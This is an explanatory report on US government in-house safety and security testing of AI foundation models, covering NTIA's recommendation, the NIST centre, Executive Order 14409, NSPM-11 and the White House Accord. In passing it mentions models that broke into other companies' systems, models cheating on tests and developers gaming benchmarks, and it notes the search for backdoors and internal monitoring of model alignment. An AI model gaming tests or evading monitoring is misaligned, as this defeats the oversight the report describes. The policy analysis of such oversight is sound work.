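# Government in-house research on the safety and security of AI foundation models and their high-risk uses

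## What is in-house government research on AI models, and where did the idea come from?

In-house government research on AI models is research and testing by a government's own employees. It examines whether large, general-purpose models are safe and secure, and what happens when people use them where mistakes could cause serious harm. In the United States, a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, does much of the public work, and other agencies do parts of it. The case for a fuller programme goes back to July 2024, when another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended that the government do its own research.

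A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The most capable foundation models at any given time are called frontier models. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download and run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

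Most people use foundation models through other products. For example, a software company might use one to build a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the notes that go home with a patient. A hospital buys the tool, and its doctors check and sign each draft. The tool is a downstream use of the model, as a bank's system for sorting loan applications would be. Problems can arise at several points. The model may explain how to make a nerve agent, a risk unrelated to the hospital. The tool may shorten long records to fit and leave out a penicillin allergy. The doctors may stop reading closely after a few hundred good drafts. Testing only the model can reveal the first problem but will miss the other two. If the model is open-weight, its developer may not even know that the hospital is using it.

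A government researcher could work at any point on this path by questioning the model directly, running the tool on invented patient records, or studying how a hospital ward uses the tool.

### The 2024 recommendation

NTIA's report covered a narrower question than the one people now cite it for. NTIA was considering whether the government should restrict the release of powerful open-weight models, which it called "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights". Its *Recommendations* advised against restrictions for now. NTIA judged the evidence too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it warned that a ban would itself make it harder to gather more. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act if the risks came to clearly outweigh the benefits.

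In-house research belongs to the first of those steps. NTIA saw it as work a government should do while it could not yet decide, and said plainly that the government was not yet able to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

NTIA said the government should do its own "active research and analysis" and keep building the wide range of expertise this requires. Agencies should work in the fields they already know and collaborate where that makes sense. NTIA's two examples were the Copyright Office, which was examining how copyright law applies to AI training, and the Department of Energy, which planned to use its supercomputers to study dual-use models. The research should also go beyond the technical properties of models to cover how AI affects people's behavior, privacy, legal consequences and downstream effects. NTIA also listed more familiar security concerns: chemical,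 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (with biology singled out), cyberattacks, and the deception of humans.

Further on, NTIA said it wanted technical specialists with access to models, but also social scientists, policy analysts and lawyers who know privacy, free speech, copyright and civil rights. A chemist can measure whether a model helps with a synthesis, but finding out whether the discharge tool has changed how doctors read requires different expertise. NTIA named no lead agency, budget or number of staff in the passage on internal research.

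Most of the reasoning also applies to closed models. The lost allergy line, for example, is just as dangerous whether the software company downloaded its model or rents it. NTIA wanted the government to test closed models because it considered what the leading ones can do now a good guide to what open-weight models will do later. It called the interval between the two the "policymaking runway", the time officials have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given capability. So even a government concerned only with open weights would need testers with access to closed models. NTIA's heading for the research, "Foundation Models and High Risk Models, including Downstream Uses", is also not limited to open-weight models.

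Irreversibility is a stronger reason to test open-weight models before release than closed ones. Once a developer has published weights, nobody can reliably recall them, whereas the developer of a closed model can patch it or switch it off. The case for testing closed models before release therefore needs further reasons.

NTIA was also wary of defining the subject by size. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had described dual-use foundation models as having tens of billions of parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion, fell below that threshold, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, so a research programme limited to the largest models would have missed them as well as Llama 3 8B.

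### Grants, contracts, company tests and regulation

Governments have other ways to learn about AI models or to influence them, and it is easy to run these together with in-house work.

Grants are the oldest alternative to in-house research. NTIA dealt with them under a separate heading, "Support External Research", and suggested giving outside researchers both direct funding and computing time. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds projects that outside scientists propose, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of the field. Grants give the government published knowledge and perhaps a better-trained workforce, but not its own team that can examine a new model at short notice.

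Work done through contracts and partnerships is harder to classify. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of test tasks meant to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the firm's partnership with the NIST centre. If a federal employee runs DualChem on a new model and interprets the scores, that run is in-house research, although the benchmark is not. It is therefore better to classify each piece of work by who did it than to classify whole programmes.

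Safety claims about many AI models seem to rely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or on vendors that companies choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on these sources, which is an overstatement. The centre's publications, which NIST lists, include evaluations of several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, as well as joint tests with the United Kingdom's institute. These publications cover only a handful of models.

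Regulation differs from in-house research because it involves the power to compel. A government laboratory can find that a model is dangerous and have no authority to stop its release. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said there should be a place where someone has checked whether a model is safe, and added, "And we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

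The centre's guidance takes the same approach. The centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly produced *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. The ninth is to notify the government.

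In the same chapter, NTIA also favoured grants for outside research, independent audits and, where the law allowed, compulsory audits. It did not propose in-house research as a replacement for any of these.

### The federal centre and its three names

The centre is slightly older than NTIA's report. The EA Crux Project, an online reference site, traces the US AI Safety Institute to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The United Kingdom set up its own institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit the following month. When NTIA wrote its recommendations, the US institute was still planning its safety tests of leading models. On 29 August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, and that November it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

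President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the institute that the order had created remained. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, from May 2025, reports that the institute narrowly escaped major cuts. At that point the administration still planned to keep "safety" in the name, and an early draft of the press release kept the institute's responsibilities largely the same.

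On 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" and that the centre would keep commercial systems secure for national security.

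Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, saw the emphasis move from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a new name for the same core mission. MacKenzie's reading has held up for testing, since the centre kept evaluating models and by 2026 was publishing results on Chinese open-weight models within months of their release. Carvao's point is more about which risks the centre looks for.

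In late May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium as well, explaining that the group had "newly expanded goals", including AI adoption (The National, 2026). In July the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the post. NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The centre was renamed a second time after Trump directed federal agencies, on 29 September 2026, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the new term and was last modified the day after the order. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the centre's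 present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so the renaming took place within two weeks of the order.

The new name is a poor guide to what the centre studies. "Superintelligence" in the name just means AI, although outside government the word usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses humans at nearly everything. Usage has not settled within government either. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

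According to Reuters, the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, a move that may matter more than the centre's name. They would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters was relaying a report by the news site The Information and had not confirmed it independently.

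### The present mandate and what NTIA asked for

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's six duties. They match almost word for word the June 2025 list reproduced by SSTI, a science-policy nonprofit, except that "SI" has replaced "AI" and the references to one particular NIST laboratory are gone. Any differences between the centre's work and NTIA's request already existed in 2025.

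On security the two overlap a good deal. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, all of which NTIA had named too. It also works on evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, which is the sort of sharing NTIA had in mind. (Classified work sits elsewhere, some of it under the later Executive Order 14409.)

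The six duties omit nearly everything on NTIA's list that concerns people and institutions. They do not cover privacy, legal consequences or how AI changes human behaviour. They also leave out deception of humans, except perhaps as part of "malign foreign influence", and do not treat downstream effects as a separate subject. Without these subjects, the centre has much less reason to hire the social scientists and lawyers. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", while NTIA had wanted the government to track unlikely ones as well.

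The centre now also assesses foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, looks for backdoors in adversaries' models, and serves as industry's main point of contact in government. Its international duty is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, whereas NTIA had wanted international work to seek agreement with other countries on how to govern these models.

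The gap may matter less than it seems, for two reasons. First, NTIA addressed its request to the whole government, so another agency may cover a subject missing from the centre's duties, as happened with copyright. Second, the centre's staff have gone somewhat beyond the six duties. NIST lists a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment, and an agreement to support evaluations when the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, buys models for USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. It also lists a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. This work is closer to the hospital example than anything in the formal mandate, but it still consists of methods and purchasing checks. A study of how the discharge tool affects patients and their doctors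 would be a different project with different staff.

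## Why should a government test models itself instead of relying on companies or outside evaluators?

Someone has to test frontier models, but it doesn't have to be the government. Developers test their own models, as do independent organisations such as METR and Apollo, and accounting and security firms have begun to sell audits. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) observes that governments are deciding whether to evaluate advanced AI themselves, support a private market in evaluation, or do both.

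The arguments for in-house work are much stronger for some testing jobs than for others. These jobs are choosing a danger, turning it into a question that a test can answer, writing the test tasks, running them on a model and working out what the scores mean. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) focus on writing tests, which a government can do alone, share with contractors, fund through grants or leave to developers. They warn that the boundaries between the jobs are not always clear.

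### Developers know more than officials

The most common argument is about information. IFP, a Washington think tank, made it in May 2026, citing a recent embarrassment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Officials had had more than a year of warning, but the White House put together a task force only in the days after release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives into an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

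According to IFP, competition keeps much of the knowledge about frontier models secret, and what does become public circulates more among experts than among officials. Briefings to policymakers are rare and sanitised. Some questions go unanswered, such as whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

The Mythos episode is weaker evidence for in-house testing than it looks, because the United States already had a testing centre and the release still surprised officials. IFP blames the centre's budget, which it wants Congress to raise. But CISA's problem was access, which more testers at NIST would not have fixed. A government could also learn a good deal by requiring companies to hand over their own test results. The remaining information argument for in-house testing is that those results would not answer questions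 the companies had not thought to ask or had preferred not to ask.

### Developers have an interest in the result

A company that tests its own model has a reason to want a good result, and the reason grows if regulators will act on it. Nobody has to cheat for this to matter. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) describes a more ordinary mechanism, in which a company rushing to capture a market leans on its evaluation team to approve the product early. AI tests are also unusually easy to game. A carmaker would struggle to cheat a well-built crash test, but a developer can train a model on published test questions and get a high score. Someone outside the company therefore has to write some of the questions and keep them private. (The federal centre's scores for DeepSeek differ from the developer's own, although test design can produce such a gap as easily as bias can.)

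Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves the problem. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to please them.

Government employees do not depend on that business, but they answer to politicians. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes financial conflicts, which disclosure and recusal can manage, from political and ideological ones, which are harder to spot and contain. The federal centre works for an administration that badly wants American companies to stay ahead of China. In May 2026 President Trump called off signing an order on model reviews because he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). These pressures are a reason to give an official finding that a Chinese model is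 weak, or an American one safe, the same scrutiny as a company's finding, though they are not evidence that anyone has biased a result.

A government does not necessarily have the means to test models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, run and repeat the tests, and keep going over time. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. The American centre is far better placed, but it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies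 it is checking for access to their unreleased closed models.

So the conflict-of-interest argument supports testers whom developers neither pay nor choose. Federal employees fit that description, but so could others.

### Some tests need secrets

A test of whether a model could help someone build a pathogen might use classified data about existing engineered pathogens. Some private-sector staff hold security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues judge large-scale work with classified material difficult there, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security.

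Secrecy gives the government a near-monopoly over only a fairly small set of tests, though probably some of the most important ones. The same paper cautions that the need for clearances "should not be overestimated". Much of the work on biological risk can test harmless skills that a weapon-maker would also need, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure that keeps failing. A virologist can write questions for those tests without a clearance.

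### Officials need staff who can judge technical claims

Even if outside evaluators were excellent and honest, officials would still have to make decisions based on their reports. IFP lists some of these decisions: at what capability level an open-weight model poses an unacceptable biological risk, what China's distance from the frontier means for export controls, and whether a foreign model contains backdoors that rule it out for critical infrastructure.

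A score alone rarely settles such a question. A model may have reached the right answer by brute force, or failed because the test question was faulty. IFP notes that evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to find out. Results also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in several steps, so a low score may only mean that the tester set it up badly. Someone who has never built or run such a test will find it hard to tell whether a low score is due to the model or the test.

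This is the strongest argument for in-house work because it does not depend on anyone else being biased or incompetent. It justifies a team big enough to keep its skills by running serious tests regularly, and close enough to decision-makers for them to ask it questions, but it does not justify a large laboratory.

### Talent, speed and duplication

Critics can object that the best people work outside government. Much of the expertise and data is in private hands, and startups attract specialists by taking risks that agencies avoid with taxpayers' money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information, partly because society would then not have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. IFP, which favours in-house testing, concedes that senior researchers would need pay above the top of the ordinary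 federal scale.

Governments' lack of technical talent is a serious objection to in-house testing, but not a permanent one. Thurnherr and colleagues think public bodies can build expertise over time with enough resources, especially where the public cares about the risk. They can also hire specialists on contract to help write a test. This takes money and coordination, but the government keeps the classified material and the oversight.

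Speed is a harder objection to answer. Even a perfect test is of little use for a release decision if it arrives after the release, and for open-weight models it may then be too late to prevent any harm. Where harm could come soon and no good test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to whoever can do it fastest. That will often be a company. The best a government can do is start early on the tests that take years to develop. IFP expects a finished set of tests to run for many years without major updates, which seems optimistic when models change every few months.

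The complaint that government testing duplicates companies' work is the weakest of these. Industry already does general capability testing well, so IFP's staffing plan assigns few people to it. IFP would still have the centre run and review such tests, partly as an independent check and partly because the government may need more precise measurements than a company does. Reproducing a company's test can also reveal errors that reading its report would not. Duplication is wasteful when the centre repeats an undisputed public benchmark instead of writing private or classified tests.

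### When one agency writes the standard and applies it

In-house testing can also create its own conflict of interest. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", companies that get it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the threshold and makes the final decision on which models meet it.

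In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that nobody outside this arrangement has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. A dangerous model escapes the process if the threshold is too high, and developers wait for no good reason if it is too low. Since the threshold is secret, neither outside researchers nor the companies' customers could easily tell if it was wrong.

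Liu's remedy, published in October 2026, is to use federally funded research and development centres, which universities, non-profits or companies run under long-term agreements with a federal sponsor. Liu names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Department of Defense would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use. Liu would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since none exist.

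The proposal is attractive partly because the centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. The centres also already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Liu accepts that another assessor adds time and expense, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities are in place.

The assessors are independent of developers, but the complaint was about the NSA. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list. An assessor sponsored by the NSA could usefully catch technical errors, but it would be less well placed to tell the NSA that the whole threshold was wrong. A centre with a different sponsor, or a second agency with the right to see the classified results, would be a better check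 on the threshold.

The objection applies only to an agency that both sets a standard and issues rulings under it. The NIST centre, whose guidance is voluntary, mostly does not do this.

### The auditors in the White House Accord

The administration's other answer is to have companies hire their own examiners. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes, sets out four layers of control:

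- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

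The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates until a meeting on 3 December, which Reuters covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's review by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

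The Accord also does not define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. A company could therefore keep its promise with an auditor that agreed to a narrow scope or helped design the controls it is now judging. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the omissions are plain from the Accord's terms.

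Outside evaluators could work under better terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. It also recommends that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. Some draft bills in Congress would go further and license private auditors.

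Even a well-designed audit of this kind would not replace government testing, because the Accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, while a government tester examines what the model can do. The auditor's reports also go to the company's board, and the Accord's four layers include no promise that officials will see them.

### What to keep, buy and leave alone

The government itself has to make the decisions that carry public authority, such as whether a model counts as a covered frontier model or whether an agency may use it. It also has to run the tests that depend on its most sensitive secrets and examine the AI systems inside its own classified networks. This fits Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine evaluation regimes in other industries, in which public bodies, or private ones they appoint, tend to do more of the work where risks are high and information is sensitive.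 Too much public involvement, however, can make a regime less efficient.

A government can buy most of what goes into a test. Contractors can write chemistry questions, build scaffolds and run large batches of tests, and a research centre can check the results. This works only if a federal employee can tell when the work is bad and send it back.

Companies should keep doing routine testing during training, when they have the fullest access and can fix what they find, and they should pay for audits of their own controls. Universities and independent groups are better suited to experimental methods, where progress comes from many teams trying ideas and repeating one another's work. The government can support them with grants, and federal staff can spot-check the most important results.

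The case for federal testers is weaker for downstream uses. Checking whether an AI tool that writes discharge summaries leaves out allergies doesn't require a security clearance, and a university hospital with a grant could probably study it better than NIST could. The case is stronger when the government runs the hospital. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, decides which tools its doctors use and holds the patient records, so its own staff are the obvious people to test those tools.

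## Which federal agencies would do the work?

Several federal agencies already test frontier models or help test them, but none is in charge of the whole effort. The centre at NIST does most of the publicly visible testing. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has made the final decision on whether a model's hacking capabilities require special handling. The cyber-defence agency CISA and the Energy Department's national laboratories have knowledge that the other two lack. No agency has a comparable role for biological risks, which is probably the largest gap in the current arrangement.

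### What each agency brings

The NIST centre already has experience testing models and contacts with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, describes the centre as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the May agreements also support testing in classified settings.

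The NSA knows how skilled attackers break into networks because its own staff do it. It also wants to use AI models itself. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* quotes its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, telling an audience in August, "We want access to all the models." Access could mean several things, from an ordinary customer account to a copy for security testing. The article also cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was trying out Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of American military networks and on finding weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This experience makes the NSA a good judge of whether a model can hack, but it also gives the agency a reason to want models early that is unrelated to whether they are safe to release.

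CISA can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies. It is better suited to identifying what an attack would hit than to running the model. If a test shows that a model can exploit a certain flaw, CISA is the agency most likely to know how many water utilities still have that flaw.

The Energy Department's laboratories have nuclear expertise that is hard to replace. Testing a model on weapon design requires someone who can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, and few people outside the weapons programme can. The laboratories also have supercomputers, which would help run large open-weight models or long batches of tests.

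### What became of TRAINS

In November 2024 the centre, then the US AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring these agencies together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Their subjects ranged from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

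The TRAINS taskforce continued after the change of administration and the centre's first change of name. NIST updated its announcement in May 2026 to say that the taskforce now had participants from more than ten agencies. Evaluators from those agencies can take part in the centre's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

The TRAINS taskforce has a weaker formal basis than its membership suggests. NIST presented it as a way to carry out President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, a month after NIST's update, and the replacement does not mention TRAINS. The taskforce may well be continuing as before, but it seems to depend on agencies being willing to send people.

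### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns defending computer networks. The part on testing is Section 3, which gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
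2. These agencies also set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of Defense.
4. The agencies design a voluntary framework. Under it a developer can ask whether a model in development meets the threshold, give the government early access, and help to choose the trusted partners.

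NIST has only a consulting role in Section 3. The agencies must consult it when they design the tests and the framework, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director consults before deciding. NIST has the most public experience of evaluating models of any agency, yet it is not guaranteed a say in what a result means. The order does not name the Department of Energy, though the three lead agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate".

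The third step is ambiguous. It has the NSA director make "such a determination", but the preceding sentence covers both the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers. Defense One interprets the phrase as deciding which models meet the threshold, while Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interprets it as deciding when to share the assessments. It could also mean that the director sets the threshold alone. Defense One's reading makes the most sense because someone has to classify individual models, and the order doesn't otherwise specify who does this.

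The Treasury has a surprisingly prominent role. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark and the Treasury first among those responsible for the voluntary framework. The Treasury also leads a new clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The order does not explain why the Treasury was chosen, but banks are obvious targets for cyberattacks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the officials most involved in the response to Mythos.

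Some critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." Koopman is right that a developer cannot opt out of the label, but the label alone does not require the developer to do anything, and the order rules out using Section 3 to create a licensing requirement. The NSA would also struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help. Koopman's objection would become much stronger if customers or other agencies started to treat the label as a judgment on the model.

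The order provides no money. Agencies are to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they have to pay for the work from existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would need and which organisations should do the technical work. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

### Testing the government's own AI

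On 5 June Trump signed a companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the AI that the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies use themselves. Testers working under the order need to find out what a model could do for an attacker, whereas those working under the memorandum need to find out whether an officer or analyst can depend on it. They need to check whether the model performs as required, whether it still works in conditions that nobody planned for, and whether staff can monitor it and step in when it goes wrong.

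The memorandum gave the NSA director, acting for the defence secretary, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to produce standard methods for this kind of testing. It also called for a plan for secure computing facilities, including an "AI test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The Energy Department is to develop ways of applying AI to national security missions through its Genesis Mission, which involves building and using AI rather than checking other developers' models.

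The NSA's AI Security Center is also to join the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs in forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their models, including from malicious distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the answers of a better one. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises and security research that companies cannot do alone.

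Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Department, and it gives NIST no role. The government could therefore end up with two sets of test methods, one from the NSA and one from the centre. Some difference is reasonable, because a tool that helps to pick military targets needs tests that a commercial chatbot does not. But both organisations have to work out how to get a model to show its full ability and how to tell when it has cheated on a test, and they would save effort by working on these problems together.

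### The August framework and the Super Intelligence Force

A White House official said on 3 August that the administration had finalised the voluntary tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed by officials.

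Various administration officials take part in the reviews, and no single office or agency runs them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who lists NIST as an implementing agency alongside the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and two White House offices. Transformer heard in July that the centre would have a "crucial" role. NIST may therefore be doing more than the order requires, though neither account says which tests it would run.

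*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework as saying that it leaves out open-weight models. Officials told companies that they might add these models later, according to Mitchell. The exemption makes some sense for now, because open-weight models lag behind the closed models that the framework covers. But once an open-weight model reaches the threshold, the framework as reported would not call for a test before the model is released, and that release cannot be undone. The NIST centre has published its assessments of Chinese open-weight models only after the models came out.

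It is also unclear how much testing has taken place under the framework. When Kosiba spoke in August, Defense One could not confirm that any company had begun providing models through it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

By then there was also the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, which Trump announced on 4 October. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that its first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force agreed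 to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

None of this is testing, so the Force matters here mainly because it could reassign the work before its 120 days end in February 2027. The risk report will cover biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity, a wider scope than Executive Order 14409's.

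### Who would test a model that can hack and help with biology?

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model that can break into a well-defended corporate network and guide a biology student through laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. The company has an agreement with the NIST centre and has joined the voluntary framework.

The process for hacking skills is fairly clear. The company asks the government whether the model meets the threshold, the agencies run the classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides. If the model meets the threshold, the company gives the government access and they choose trusted partners together. CISA would be well placed to advise on which power companies or banks should get the model first, so that they can find and fix their own weaknesses. The centre can run unclassified cyber tests at the same time, which is useful because people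 without security clearances can read the results. If the centre and the NSA disagree, the NSA director's view prevails, and the order does not require the director to hear the centre's view.

The classified benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model's biological capabilities cannot make it a covered frontier model. Work on biological risks falls to the centre, whose mandate includes biosecurity and which can ask the National Institutes of Health and the national laboratories for help through TRAINS. The order sets no biological threshold for judging the results and names no official to decide whether a model has crossed one. It also does not provide for trusted partners in biology, such as the companies that make DNA to order, which would want to tighten their checks on customers if the results were alarming. In that case, the centre can warn the model's developer and tell the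 rest of the government, but the developer decides how to respond.

Neither the order nor the memorandum says who would lead biological testing that needs classified information. The centre, the Energy laboratories and the Department of Defense could each reasonably assume that another was doing it.

Small changes to the example widen the gaps. If the model were just as good at biology but mediocre at hacking, it would not qualify as a covered frontier model, and the only federal testing before release would be whatever the centre and the company had agreed on. If the company planned to publish the weights, the framework would not apply even to the model's hacking skills.

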